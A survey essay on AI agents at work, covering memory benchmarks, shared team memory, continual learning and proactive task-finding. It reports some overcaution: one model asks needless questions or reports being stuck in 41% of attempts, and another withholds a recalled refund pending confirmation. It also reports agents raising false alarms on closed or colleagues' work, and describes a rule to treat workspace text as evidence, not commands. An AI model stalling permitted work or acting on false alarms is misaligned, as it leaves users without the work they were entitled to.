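The best conventional search system scored 48.5%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which searched the recordings as files, scored 69.3%, and a version with added instructions and helper scripts scored 72.5%. Unmodified Codex took about three minutes per question, which would be acceptable before a day's work but slow for a chat. Pitfalls were the hardest subject. In a separate test, Codex received only the recordings that contained the answers. It got 98.6% of questions about layouts and other fixed features right, but only 51.7% of those about pitfalls. A carrier sending its file twice after holidays is a pitfall of this kind, so an agent may find the right record and still get the answer wrong.

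*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tests whether an agent uses its memory when nothing prompts it to. The agent processes several years of simulated messages from a startup chief executive, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager, about 500,000 tokens per person, and then receives 600 tasks. In one task, the executive is out early and wants a small latte for pickup. The agent has to order from Blue Bottle, because the executive once mentioned going there on early mornings. Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in both runs with the relevant messages and failed in both runs without them.

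The best combination, GPT-5.6 Luna with the memory product Mem0, completed 70.67% of the tasks. The same model with the harness's built-in memory completed 65.67% at about two-thirds of the cost. Rathi and colleagues work for the company behind Mem0, but with Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the rival product Honcho came first with 35.83%. Luna had already completed every task when given the right messages, so most of its failures are probably failures of memory. The other models may also have struggled with the tasks themselves.

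These tasks need only one to four graded actions. In *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each task is a chain of about seven subtasks in separate sessions, and later subtasks depend on what happened in earlier ones. For example, an agent that bought a camera body in one session has to find a lens that fits it in another. *MemoryArena* tested models from around the end of 2025 with various kinds of memory, and average success ranged from 9% to 20%. Some of these systems had nearly perfect scores on an older test of questions about conversations. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the sets of purchases. Newer models would probably do better.

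Adding a memory system did not reliably help. In the shopping tasks, a small OpenAI model failed to complete a single set with any of the nine systems that He and colleagues tested. The systems helped more in web research, where a single task could produce over 120,000 tokens of history. Plain keyword search raised the same model's success rate there from 6% to 28%.

Even a correct memory may have no effect on what the agent does. In Mishra and Mishra's tests of changed facts, search found the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Huang and colleagues found that retrieving more entries improved answers to questions but could harm decisions in a simulated household. Measurements on one model suggest that its attention moved from the current situation to the retrieved text.

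### Memory that a team shares

A memory that serves one person mostly has to be accurate. If a whole team shares it, the agent also has to track who may see each entry and whose statements are authoritative. Suppose a hotel chain's controller tells one team member about a new deadline and mentions that she is about to have surgery. Everyone who works with the hotel chain should know about the deadline, but the news about her surgery should probably stay with the person she told.

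Wang and colleagues sort memories by which people and agents may read them. An entry can be available to one person using one agent, to one person using any agent, to anyone using a particular agent, or to everyone. Their system separates private material from reusable lessons before saving anything, and it can save private material only to its owner's memory. They tested the system with five simulated users and seven agents over three rounds of mostly programming tasks.

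In the last round, agents passed 72.0% of tasks without memory, 77.6% with a separate memory for each pair of user and agent, and 85.5% with one store shared by everyone. The version with all four levels of access and a regular review of its entries reached 89.8%, so most of the gain came from sharing. But the shared store kept 11% of users' personal preferences, such as how to format a document, while the four-level version kept 89%. Planted private facts appeared where another user could read them in at most 0.02% of checks, and preferences did in 3.6%. The four-level version also raised the cost per task about elevenfold, though a cheaper variant reached 87.1% at four times the original cost.

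Many companies would start with ordinary access roles. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) uses three roles. Owners control a workspace and its memory, stewards can edit it, and viewers can only consult it and add their own data. These roles determine who can open the memory, but an agent that has read everything still has to decide what to tell each person. *GateMem* (2026) tests this decision with 2,218 checks in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. In a hospital, for instance, a relative may learn the time of an appointment but not the lab results.

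*GateMem* scores an agent by multiplying three rates: how often it answers legitimate requests properly, how often it withholds protected information, and how often it honors earlier deletion requests. An agent that achieves 90% on each scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. No system did well on all three. Putting the full history in the context window often gave the best overall result but used many tokens. Systems that used fewer tokens by relying on search or a separate memory still revealed information that the person asking had no right to see or that someone had asked them to delete.

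Memory entries can also conflict. Suppose a salesperson at the restaurant-equipment company writes that the hotel chain's report could move to the fifteenth, and the account manager never agrees. Yehia and colleagues warn that a memory that always overwrites older entries would replace the approved deadline with this proposal. Overwriting worked well in Mishra and Mishra's tests, but there a single user was revising their own instructions, so the latest statement was the right one. In a company, the latest statement may come from someone without the authority to decide.

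Yehia and colleagues' system, Mem++, stores every document whole, with its date and, where known, its author, and leaves the answering model to choose between versions. They tested it on 73 questions about 443 documents from a fictional organization, written over 18 months. With GPT-4.1 mini, Mem++ scored 57.6% and ordinary document search scored 55.0%. Systems that broke the documents down into facts, notes or links scored between 36.9% and 44.5%. Keeping whole documents evidently helps, but it does little for questions about the chain of reasons behind a decision, even though preserving reasons was one of the arguments for it. On those questions Mem++ scored 21.5%, and Zep, one of the systems that broke documents down, scored 20.7%. The test also included no separate author labels, so it cannot show whether they would help an agent recognize who had authority.

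*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes settling who has authority over a claim before it enters the shared memory. A company would decide who can approve an entry and what evidence they need, and a person or a fixed procedure would resolve disputes. Under such a rule, the salesperson's message would remain a proposal until the account manager confirmed it.

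Some agents already hesitate to act on what they remember. In one of Mishra and Mishra's checks, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly recalled a refund that had grown over several conversations but sometimes refused to pay it. It noted that the only evidence was its own messages repeating what the customer had said, and it asked for a supervisor's confirmation. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but many employers would disagree.

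Without such checks, a false entry can spread quickly, because an agent with shared memory may use one person's entry in its work for someone else. If the fifteenth is saved as the deadline, an agent may plan the report for the fourteenth, ask the warehouse for figures by the twelfth, and save both dates in its project notes. Another agent that checks the deadline then finds several records that agree, though all of them come from the salesperson's message. Correcting the first entry leaves the others unchanged. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, concludes that a retraction has to reach every copy derived from the original, and that work on shared memory seldom tests this. Linking each entry to its source would help someone find the copies in the store, but the warehouse would still need an email with the corrected date.

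## Learning from corrections and practice on the job

An agent could remember the manager's instruction to leave warranty replacements out of a report, and follow it each time it writes that report, without getting any better at the job. The operations analyst also understood the reason. Suppose the reason was that the manufacturer pays for these replacements, so they don't add to what returns cost the company. She would then know to leave them out of a cost report she has never written before, but to include them in a report on which fryers break most often.

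What an agent does depends on its model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and on what the harness gives the model to read. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, therefore describes learning as a change to either or both:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness stores, such as notes and skill files, and e for new experience, including feedback. U is the procedure that turns experience into new weights θ′ and new stored material s′. An agent that learns only by writing things down leaves θ unchanged.

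### Written lessons and procedures

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way of learning through writing. The agent receives a task along with the skill files it has written so far. It does the task, reads an evaluator's feedback, and may then write a new file or revise an old one. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance. The tasks get harder, and later ones often need skills from earlier ones. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents did better when they worked through the tasks in order than when they started each one afresh.

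The skill files themselves seem to account for little of this improvement. For two models and three fields, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in context but wrote no files. Agents that started afresh scored about 0.47 on average, while experienced agents scored about 0.57 with or without files. Files helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, but the plain history was often better for open-ended tasks. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more files than the others but reused them less often, which suggests that many of its files described a single task rather than a general method.

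A good file is also useless if the agent doesn't open it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synergy* that agents shouldn't have to recognize which stored procedure applies. Their system scores past work and automatically retrieves successful examples when a new task arrives. The agent then depends on the search, which can miss a relevant lesson just as it can miss a relevant memory.

Like other note files, written lessons are open to a manager's corrections, and the company can usually give them to a newer model.

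### Training the model itself

Some expertise is hard to write down. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out that it may exist only in repeated examples, corrections and subtle judgments. The main argument for changing a model's weights is that training can pick up patterns nobody has put into words.

Using a model doesn't normally change its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. To learn from such feedback, the model needs further training, in which a program shows it examples and adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely.

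A model uses the same weights for many skills, so an adjustment that improves its cost reports may change weights it also needs for writing polite emails. If the new training examples include no emails, nothing in the training corrects the damage. Researchers have known about severe losses of this kind, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones or by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested methods for limiting forgetting on data from the engineering company Bosch. The models had to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations introduced over five years, and the machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all. The tested methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives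 such as ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration. Forgetting is therefore manageable in at least some narrow applications. It is harder to control in an agent that does a whole job, because a company can't test every skill the agent might have lost.

A third remedy is to freeze the original model and train a small addition to it, called an adapter. In LoRA, a popular method, a large table of weights W stays fixed and the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two much narrower tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But the model can still lose skills while the adapter is in use, and repeated training can overwrite what the adapter learned earlier. According to Transformer, adapters work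 for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

Google researchers have instead tried changing the model's design. In their Nested Learning approach, some weights adapt quickly to new information while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less." The researchers had demonstrated the approach on models with at most 1.3 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, and had not tested whether the models could acquire new skills in real-world settings.

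### Few corrections and many employers

Training usually needs many examples with clear right answers, but a manager may offer only one sentence of correction, or nothing at all. A manager who says nothing about an agent's report may approve of it or may not have read it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, co-founder of the start-up Engram, says that the usual training tools rely on clear measures of success, while in much real work it is hard to say what makes a result good.

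One way around the shortage is to get more training out of each correction. Dantuluri's *continualcode* describes a coding agent that trains on every correction. With two small models, its results on programming problems improved sharply at first and then leveled off. Another option is to generate practice examples from the correction, but whoever generates them has to know which cases the correction applies to. If fifty examples teach the agent to leave warranty replacements out of every report, it will also leave them out of the report on broken fryers, which should include them.

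A model that serves many companies also has to handle conflicting rules. Another seller of kitchen equipment, for example, may want warranty replacements in its cost reports. Training one model on both companies' corrections would teach it contradictory rules and could reveal one company's private information to the other.

Engram trains a separate model for each team, mostly using adapters, on the team's documents and its conversations with agents. Its partners include Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it is easiest to use with open models. Unless the developer of a closed model cooperates, an employer may have to choose between the most capable model and one trained on the company's own data.

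Another start-up, Trajectory, has customers including Harvey and the sales software company Clay. According to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, Trajectory updates its models once a week and hopes to eventually update them daily. On a weekly schedule, a correction made on Monday may have to stay in the agent's notes for days before it can affect the weights.

Whether a lesson belongs in the weights depends partly on how often the agent needs it. Flybridge's *The Continual Learning Opportunity*, an investor's analysis, notes that weight updates make training more expensive, while memory systems add to the cost of every use. Engram's other co-founder, Dan Biderman, said that a trained model could answer some questions about a company in 100 tokens where the best general models would need 100,000, though he gave this as an example, not a test result. He also acknowledged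 that facts that change often are hard to train into weights. The hotel chain's deadline is therefore better kept in a note, while the company's general way of writing reports might be worth training.

The company also needs its clients' permission. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a client's material, each of which needs its own permission: using it for the current task, keeping it for later tasks, and training a model on it. The hotel chain might agree to the first and refuse the last. If the chain later withdraws its consent, the company can easily delete a note, but it may have to retrain an adapter without the chain's data to remove that data's influence.

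Finally, each update produces a model that nobody has tested. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before deployment may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Someone would also have to repeat the employer's own checks after every update.

### Twelve hours with and without experience

An agent's score on a long task tends to rise as it keeps working, but this could be luck, because more attempts give it more chances of a good result. ByteDance Seed, a research group at TikTok's parent company, tested this explanation in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and professional work. The agent can test its work as it goes and submit versions to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments.

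Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks. In one condition, it worked in a single run and kept its files and all the feedback. In the other, it split the 12 hours into six two-hour attempts, each from scratch. The single run scored 43.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six attempts.

The single run and the six fresh attempts had the same total time, and both were scored by their best result so far, so both could benefit from luck. If repeated tries were all that mattered, the single run should have had no advantage. The 6.9-point gain must come from something the agent kept during the single run but lost with each fresh start.

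The agent kept unfinished work as well as lessons. A person who returns to a half-written program will usually get further than one who starts again, even if they have learned nothing. To measure the effect of the lessons alone, the researchers could delete the work every two hours but let the agent keep its notes.

Another comparison suggests that agents' own notes lose something useful. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one, although it could save files in both cases.

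GPT-5.5 used feedback to improve its work within a single task, which was to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted 224 versions, more than most managers would comment on. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, but the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The biggest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that one part of the analysis was limiting the score, and the agent concentrated on that part.

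Across all 134 tasks, the average best score S after t hours closely follows a curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and β determines how steeply the curve rises. Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so most of its progress came early. Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the leading models' two-hour gains roughly doubled every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. This is strong evidence that agents are getting better at learning within a task, but because each run ends with its task, it doesn't show whether they can carry lessons to the next one, as an employee must.

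### From one day to the next

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether lessons last until the next working day, using a simulated workplace in which an agent acts as a trainee. The learning test had 50 scenarios of two to six tasks each, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting. After the first day, the agent learned which checkpoints it had missed and wrote lessons for itself. On the second day, it got the same types of task in the same order, but with different details.

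| Model | Tasks | Day one | Day two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The scores are the average share of checkpoints passed. Experience raised scores slightly on hard tasks and lowered them by more on easy ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how the agents wrote their lessons. Each lesson came from a missed checkpoint, but on the second day the agent might fail at a different one. Agents had missed few checkpoints on easy tasks, so they had fewer lessons to draw on than for hard tasks, and those few could mislead them.

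In a further experiment, people gave GPT-4o hints on some of the hard tasks, and its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. It could evidently follow good advice much better than it could derive it from its own mistakes. But people wrote the hints for these particular tasks, so they are more like a colleague's help with a current task than a lesson learned from earlier work.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, so both were already old when the study came out, and the learning test included no newer model. The results show that written lessons can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens with the agents of late 2026.

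*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested newer models on 120 sequences of five assignments, with each sequence set in one professional role. In one sequence, an engineer works out which bug fixes a company's chip needs, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and finally writes a notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes across all 120 sequences. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of assignments with one submission each. It passed 47.7% when it could revise failed work once after learning which category of requirement it had missed.

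These scores are low partly because one failure ends the sequence, and the remaining assignments count as failed too. With one revision allowed, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. Its pass rates on the later assignments it reached were 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, in order. These rates don't clearly show improvement with experience, but they don't rule it out, because the later assignments have more requirements and the sequences that the agent failed have dropped out. The benchmark's creators say that measuring what the agent learned across sequences would require a matched run in which it loses its notes before each sequence.

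Results on this benchmark depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With the same six models and one revision allowed, agents passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. A company might therefore get better results from the same model by changing the harness, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from learning.

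### What would count as learning like an employee

A fair test has to compare an agent with itself, because a capable agent can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this by running each agent both with and without its earlier experience. Their measure, called normalized gain, is:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

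An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, which counts as a gain of 25%. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4% across six kinds of work. More elaborate ways of keeping experience seldom helped. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the whole history and 20.2% with the memory product Mem0, but only 7.8% with a notepad that it maintained itself. The study did not test agents that update their weights.

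In one task, agents answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. Halfway through, the names and formats of the database's tables changed. Agents often held on to an early wrong belief even after feedback showed that their answers were incorrect.

A positive gain is not enough for a drop-in remote worker. What an agent learns should also transfer to new tasks, come from few corrections, and leave its other work unharmed. The warranty example could test all three. The manager explains once, in ordinary words, why warranty replacements don't belong in a cost report. Some weeks later, in a new session, the agent has to write three things:

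- a cost report of a kind it has never produced, which should leave the replacements out
- the report on broken fryers, which should include them
- the month-end figures, which the correction doesn't affect

For comparison, an identical agent that never received the correction does the same work. If the corrected agent does better on the new cost report, the lesson has transferred. If it does worse on either of the others, the lesson has caused damage. The number of reminders it needs before it consistently gets such reports right shows how quickly it learns. A third copy, with the correction in its prompt, would help show whether a failure came from not recalling the lesson or from not knowing how to apply it.

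Asawa and colleagues measured something close to transfer by looking separately at the first problem after each change in the environment, when an agent can rely only on what it learned before. GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no gain on these first problems, and most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the current version of a task. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept more of its older knowledge but adapted less well to new information, and an employee needs to do both.

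*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research tasks and measures how earlier work affects their starting point, their exploration and their final result. A test that scores only the final result can miss transfer. For example, an experienced analyst may produce the same report as a newcomer in half the time.

Liu sets a stricter standard for human-level learning. He told Transformer that an AI system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and figure out what problem it is trying to solve. The analyst did this when she discovered that a carrier sends its file twice after public holidays, since nobody had corrected her or told her there was anything to learn. To test an agent for this ability, an employer could leave the duplicates in the data without comment and see what the agent does after the next holiday.

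## Finding work without being told

A language model does nothing between prompts, so something has to start an agent before it can notice that the carrier has sent its file twice again. To work without being asked, the agent needs a harness that opens sessions automatically.

### From a trigger to a task

An agent that starts work without being told usually does so when a timer goes off, a message arrives or a record changes, for example when a meeting moves to another day. Caddy, an assistant that works through iMessage, contacts its user at a scheduled time or after a meaningful change in a connected email account, calendar or Slack workspace.

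The trigger that starts an agent's session limits what the agent can find. An incoming message can alert it to a customer's complaint, but would not have led anyone to the faulty fryers that the operations analyst noticed while browsing the returns data. Nobody had written about them, and each return looked ordinary on its own. A weekly timer could lead an agent to them, but only if the agent spent the session looking for patterns without knowing whether any existed.

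The agent has to turn a mass of messages and records into a list of tasks. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent developed at Microsoft does this. It first gathers signals about the employee it works for to establish their role and current projects. It then opens every message that a person has sent within a set period, and searches the calendar and files. It extracts obligations from these, including direct requests, promises the employee has made, follow-ups and action items from meetings. It ignores updates that call for no action.

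The agent also has to check that each obligation is still open and belongs to its own user, since a later reply may have settled the matter or the request may be for someone else. It lists the remaining tasks with the records that support them. Its instructions are to treat everything it reads in the workspace as evidence and never as a command, which should prevent a stranger from directing it by email. It then has to either do each task or suggest it.

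### Acting on a guess

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for deciding whether to act on a guess about what someone wants. Its example is LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

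The rule compares two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, C the cost of acting when the user doesn't want it, and B the cost of doing nothing when the user does. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × B. The two are equal at the threshold:

p* = C / (C + B)

The agent should act if p is above p* and leave the matter alone if it is below.

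Suppose a restaurant owner emails the analyst that Tuesday no longer works for his oven delivery. Her agent guesses that she wants it to rebook the delivery, but a salesperson may have already done so, and a second booking would cause confusion. Horvitz rates each outcome from 0 to 1. The ratings here are invented.

| The agent's choice | She wants it to rebook | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rebook the delivery | 1.0 | 0.2 |
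| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ask her first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An unwanted booking is rated 0.2 out of 1.0, a loss of 0.8, and failing to make a wanted one is rated 0.6, a loss of 0.4. If the agent can only act or do nothing, it should book only when the chance that she wants the booking is above 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%, so an agent that is 60% sure should do nothing. If the van is being loaded tonight, doing nothing when she wants a new date is worse. Lowering that rating from 0.6 to 0.2 doubles the loss to 0.8 and lowers the threshold to 50%, so being 60% sure is enough to act. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which can raise the threshold.

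When the agent can ask, it has two thresholds. With the ratings in the table, it should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 87.5%, and rebook above that. Asking is best over a wide range because a question does little harm here and a wrong booking does a lot.

The rule depends on a reliable estimate of p. LookOut had to recognize only one kind of goal, and Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. An agent doing a whole job has to guess at goals that nobody has listed, and the harm from a mistake varies from task to task. Horvitz noted that designers or users can also set the thresholds directly, though they are still implicitly judging how much harm mistakes would do.

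When an agent offers help also matters. Horvitz found that the longer an email was, the longer people spent on it before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help on longer emails.

### Finding requests in a simulated company

AutoBuddy-Bench (Chen et al., November 2026) tests how well agents find and complete work. Software generated a company with employees, projects, business systems and six months of events, then produced the emails, chats, calendars and documents those events would have left behind. Each task comes from an event in this history, so the software can compute the correct outcome from the company's records and rules.

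In one illustration, a research lab has to choose one of three versions of a model it has trained. Version B has the lowest error, but it was trained on more data, and the lab's rule allows comparisons only between versions trained on the same data. The agent should email the team lead and recommend version A. It receives no prompt about any of this, so it has to find the lead's request among the engineer's messages and then find the rule.

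The test has 120 tasks for 44 employees. The largest group, 49 tasks, involves changing records in customer-support, sales, finance or human-resources systems. Others require a document, a research decision or a review of staff numbers. The agent first reads one employee's workspace as it stood on a particular day and lists the tasks it finds. It then attempts each real task on its list in a new session, with permission to send messages and change records. A program compares the workspace before and after, so an agent gets no credit for a change it only says it made.

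The end-to-end score is the average score over all tasks, counting each task the agent never found as zero. Claude Opus 5.5 found about 95% of the tasks and averaged 0.74 on those it attempted, so its end-to-end score was about 0.70. Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each with the same agent software. The table shows eight of them, with counts averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Tasks missed (of 120) | False alarms | Score on tasks found | End-to-end score |
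|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 12 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 53 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7 | 74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 12 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 127 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Weak models lose much of their score by missing tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half of them, which accounts for 65% of the credit it lost. Most misses happened on days when the agent found other tasks, so the typical failure is to overlook or misread one request among several.

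The five strongest models missed only three to nine tasks per run, and most of the credit they lost was on tasks they found but didn't do fully correctly. They did worst in the business systems, where an agent has to change every record that a policy covers and no others. They earned 0.45 to 0.56 per task there, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 on tasks involving documents and messages. Some of their failures were small but would annoy a colleague. Opus 5.5 shared a document with one person but not with the three outside contacts who also needed it. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly listed some failed computing jobs but posted the list in a chat instead of emailing it as requested.

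GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every task, more than any other model, but it asked a question or reported that it was stuck in 41% of its attempts. GPT-6 Luna did so in 55% of its attempts, and Opus 5.5 in 7%. Some of the questions were unnecessary. On three tasks about a list of risks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material in every run, while Opus 5.5 completed all three perfectly each time with the same material.

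The test may still underrate GPT-6.1 Sol as a colleague, because each task allows only one attempt, which ends if the model asks a question. Attempts that ended this way account for 71% of the credit the model lost. If they had all earned full marks once the question was answered, its end-to-end score would have been about 0.87, the highest of any model. This is an upper limit because some of those attempts would still have failed. Colleagues would also have had to answer a great many questions.

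### False alarms

Across all the runs, the agents listed 1,663 tasks that their users didn't need to do. Of these, 60% reopened a request that someone had already dealt with, and 28% took on a request that belonged to a colleague. Most of the rest came from background material that contained no request. Almost all the records the agents cited (99.6%) existed, but the agents misjudged what they meant.

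The models raised different kinds of false alarms. Grok 4.7 listed about 78 closed items per run and treated 88% of them as open, but it rarely took on a colleague's work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same mistake with only 9% of the closed items it listed. Claude Haiku 4.5 took on 71 requests per run that were meant for other people, and raised about two false alarms for every real task it found.

These mistakes hardly affect the end-to-end score, because the benchmark doesn't let agents act on their false alarms. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though about four in ten of the tasks it presented as open were false alarms. In a real company, such an agent might send a customer a second answer that contradicts the first, or change a record that a colleague is working on. An employer might therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly higher but raised about eight times as many false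 alarms.

An agent that keeps a good record of finished work might reopen less of it. AutoBuddy can add new evidence to a task it already knows about, and it reopens a completed task only after a newer explicit request. These features had little chance to help in the test, because the agent started each day with an empty task list. The measured false-alarm rates may therefore be higher than they would be for an agent with a reliable memory that has worked in the same job for months.

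*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a multi-day test that could examine whether an agent finds work without being told. It has ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days. Some include a need that has lapsed or that someone has already met, and the agent should not act on it. In another case, the agent prepares a new flight booking while the user sleeps and books it after the user approves in the morning.

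### Problems that nobody has reported

Every task in AutoBuddy-Bench starts with a request somewhere in the workspace. The analyst who found the faulty fryers had a harder job because nobody had asked for anything. PROBE, from *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the analyst's situation. Each of its 1,000 test cases gives a model about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to a fictional employee, with one important problem hidden among them, such as a missed deadline or a review that is holding up other people.

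The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem and choose one of about 25 possible actions. If a document is missing, for instance, the right action might be to send a reminder to the employee responsible. Escalating to management or rewriting the document would be plausible but worse. The model also has to fill in the details, such as who should get the reminder and how urgent it is.

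The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.40 out of 1 on the final action. Both are from 2025, and current models would probably do better. When models failed to identify the problem, they got the root cause wrong about three-quarters of the time on average, and they often blamed the wrong person. Once a model understood the problem, it chose the wrong type of action only about 10% of the time, though it often left out or misstated important details.

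Searching was especially difficult. Three GPT-5-mini agents that had to find documents with search tools scored between 0.05 and 0.11, although the same model did nearly as well as GPT-5 when given all the documents at once. A search normally starts from a question, and these agents didn't know what they were looking for. A real company has far more than 80 documents per employee, so an agent can't read everything instead of searching.

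Human annotators also made mistakes, even though Pasternak and colleagues gave them a much easier version of the task, with the irrelevant documents removed and the rest summarized. The three annotators averaged 0.71 on identifying the problem and 0.67 on the action. Some cases must therefore be hard to judge even when the evidence is easy to find, and a perfect score may not be a realistic target.

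PROBE also doesn't test whether a model can recognize that nothing is wrong, because every case contains a problem. The analyst will usually find nothing worth pursuing when she browses the returns data. An agent that always expected a problem would regularly raise false alarms.

### Suggestions to a simulated user

A suggestion also has to come at a good moment. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, tested this by having a second language model play a phone user. In one example, the user has a half-finished shopping list and gets a message from a roommate that the soap has run out. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

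The assistant watches the simulated user move between apps, and can read everything but can't make changes. At each turn it either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant can make changes in all the apps and completes the task by itself. If the user refuses, it goes back to watching. Nathani and colleagues measured how often the assistant proposed a task, how often the user accepted, and whether the user's goal was met.

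| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |

GPT-5 made a proposal more than twice as often as Sonnet 4.5 but met fewer goals. Every model was unreliable. Over four attempts at each of 143 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once on 60.8% but all four times on only 18.2%.

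Some proposals came too early. The assistant might read a whole email and suggest a meeting while the user had seen only the notification. The user would then ignore the suggestion and open the email first. This happened with 17.8% of Sonnet 4.5's proposals and 74.7% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Horvitz dealt with the same problem by making LookOut wait.

Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user doesn't get tired, and that real people differ in how far they trust an assistant. A person who gets three useless suggestions in one morning may turn the feature off, and these percentages wouldn't reflect that. The scores also can't be compared directly with those of AutoBuddy-Bench or PROBE, because each test defines success differently and the models come from different periods.

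### Agents on sale

In 2025 Fidji Simo of OpenAI wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that most agents still needed to be told what to do. To address this, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on 29 September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). It monitors ongoing work and either suggests the next step or completes it, and users can also reach it through Slack or Microsoft Teams. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among the workplace tasks OpenAI advertises.

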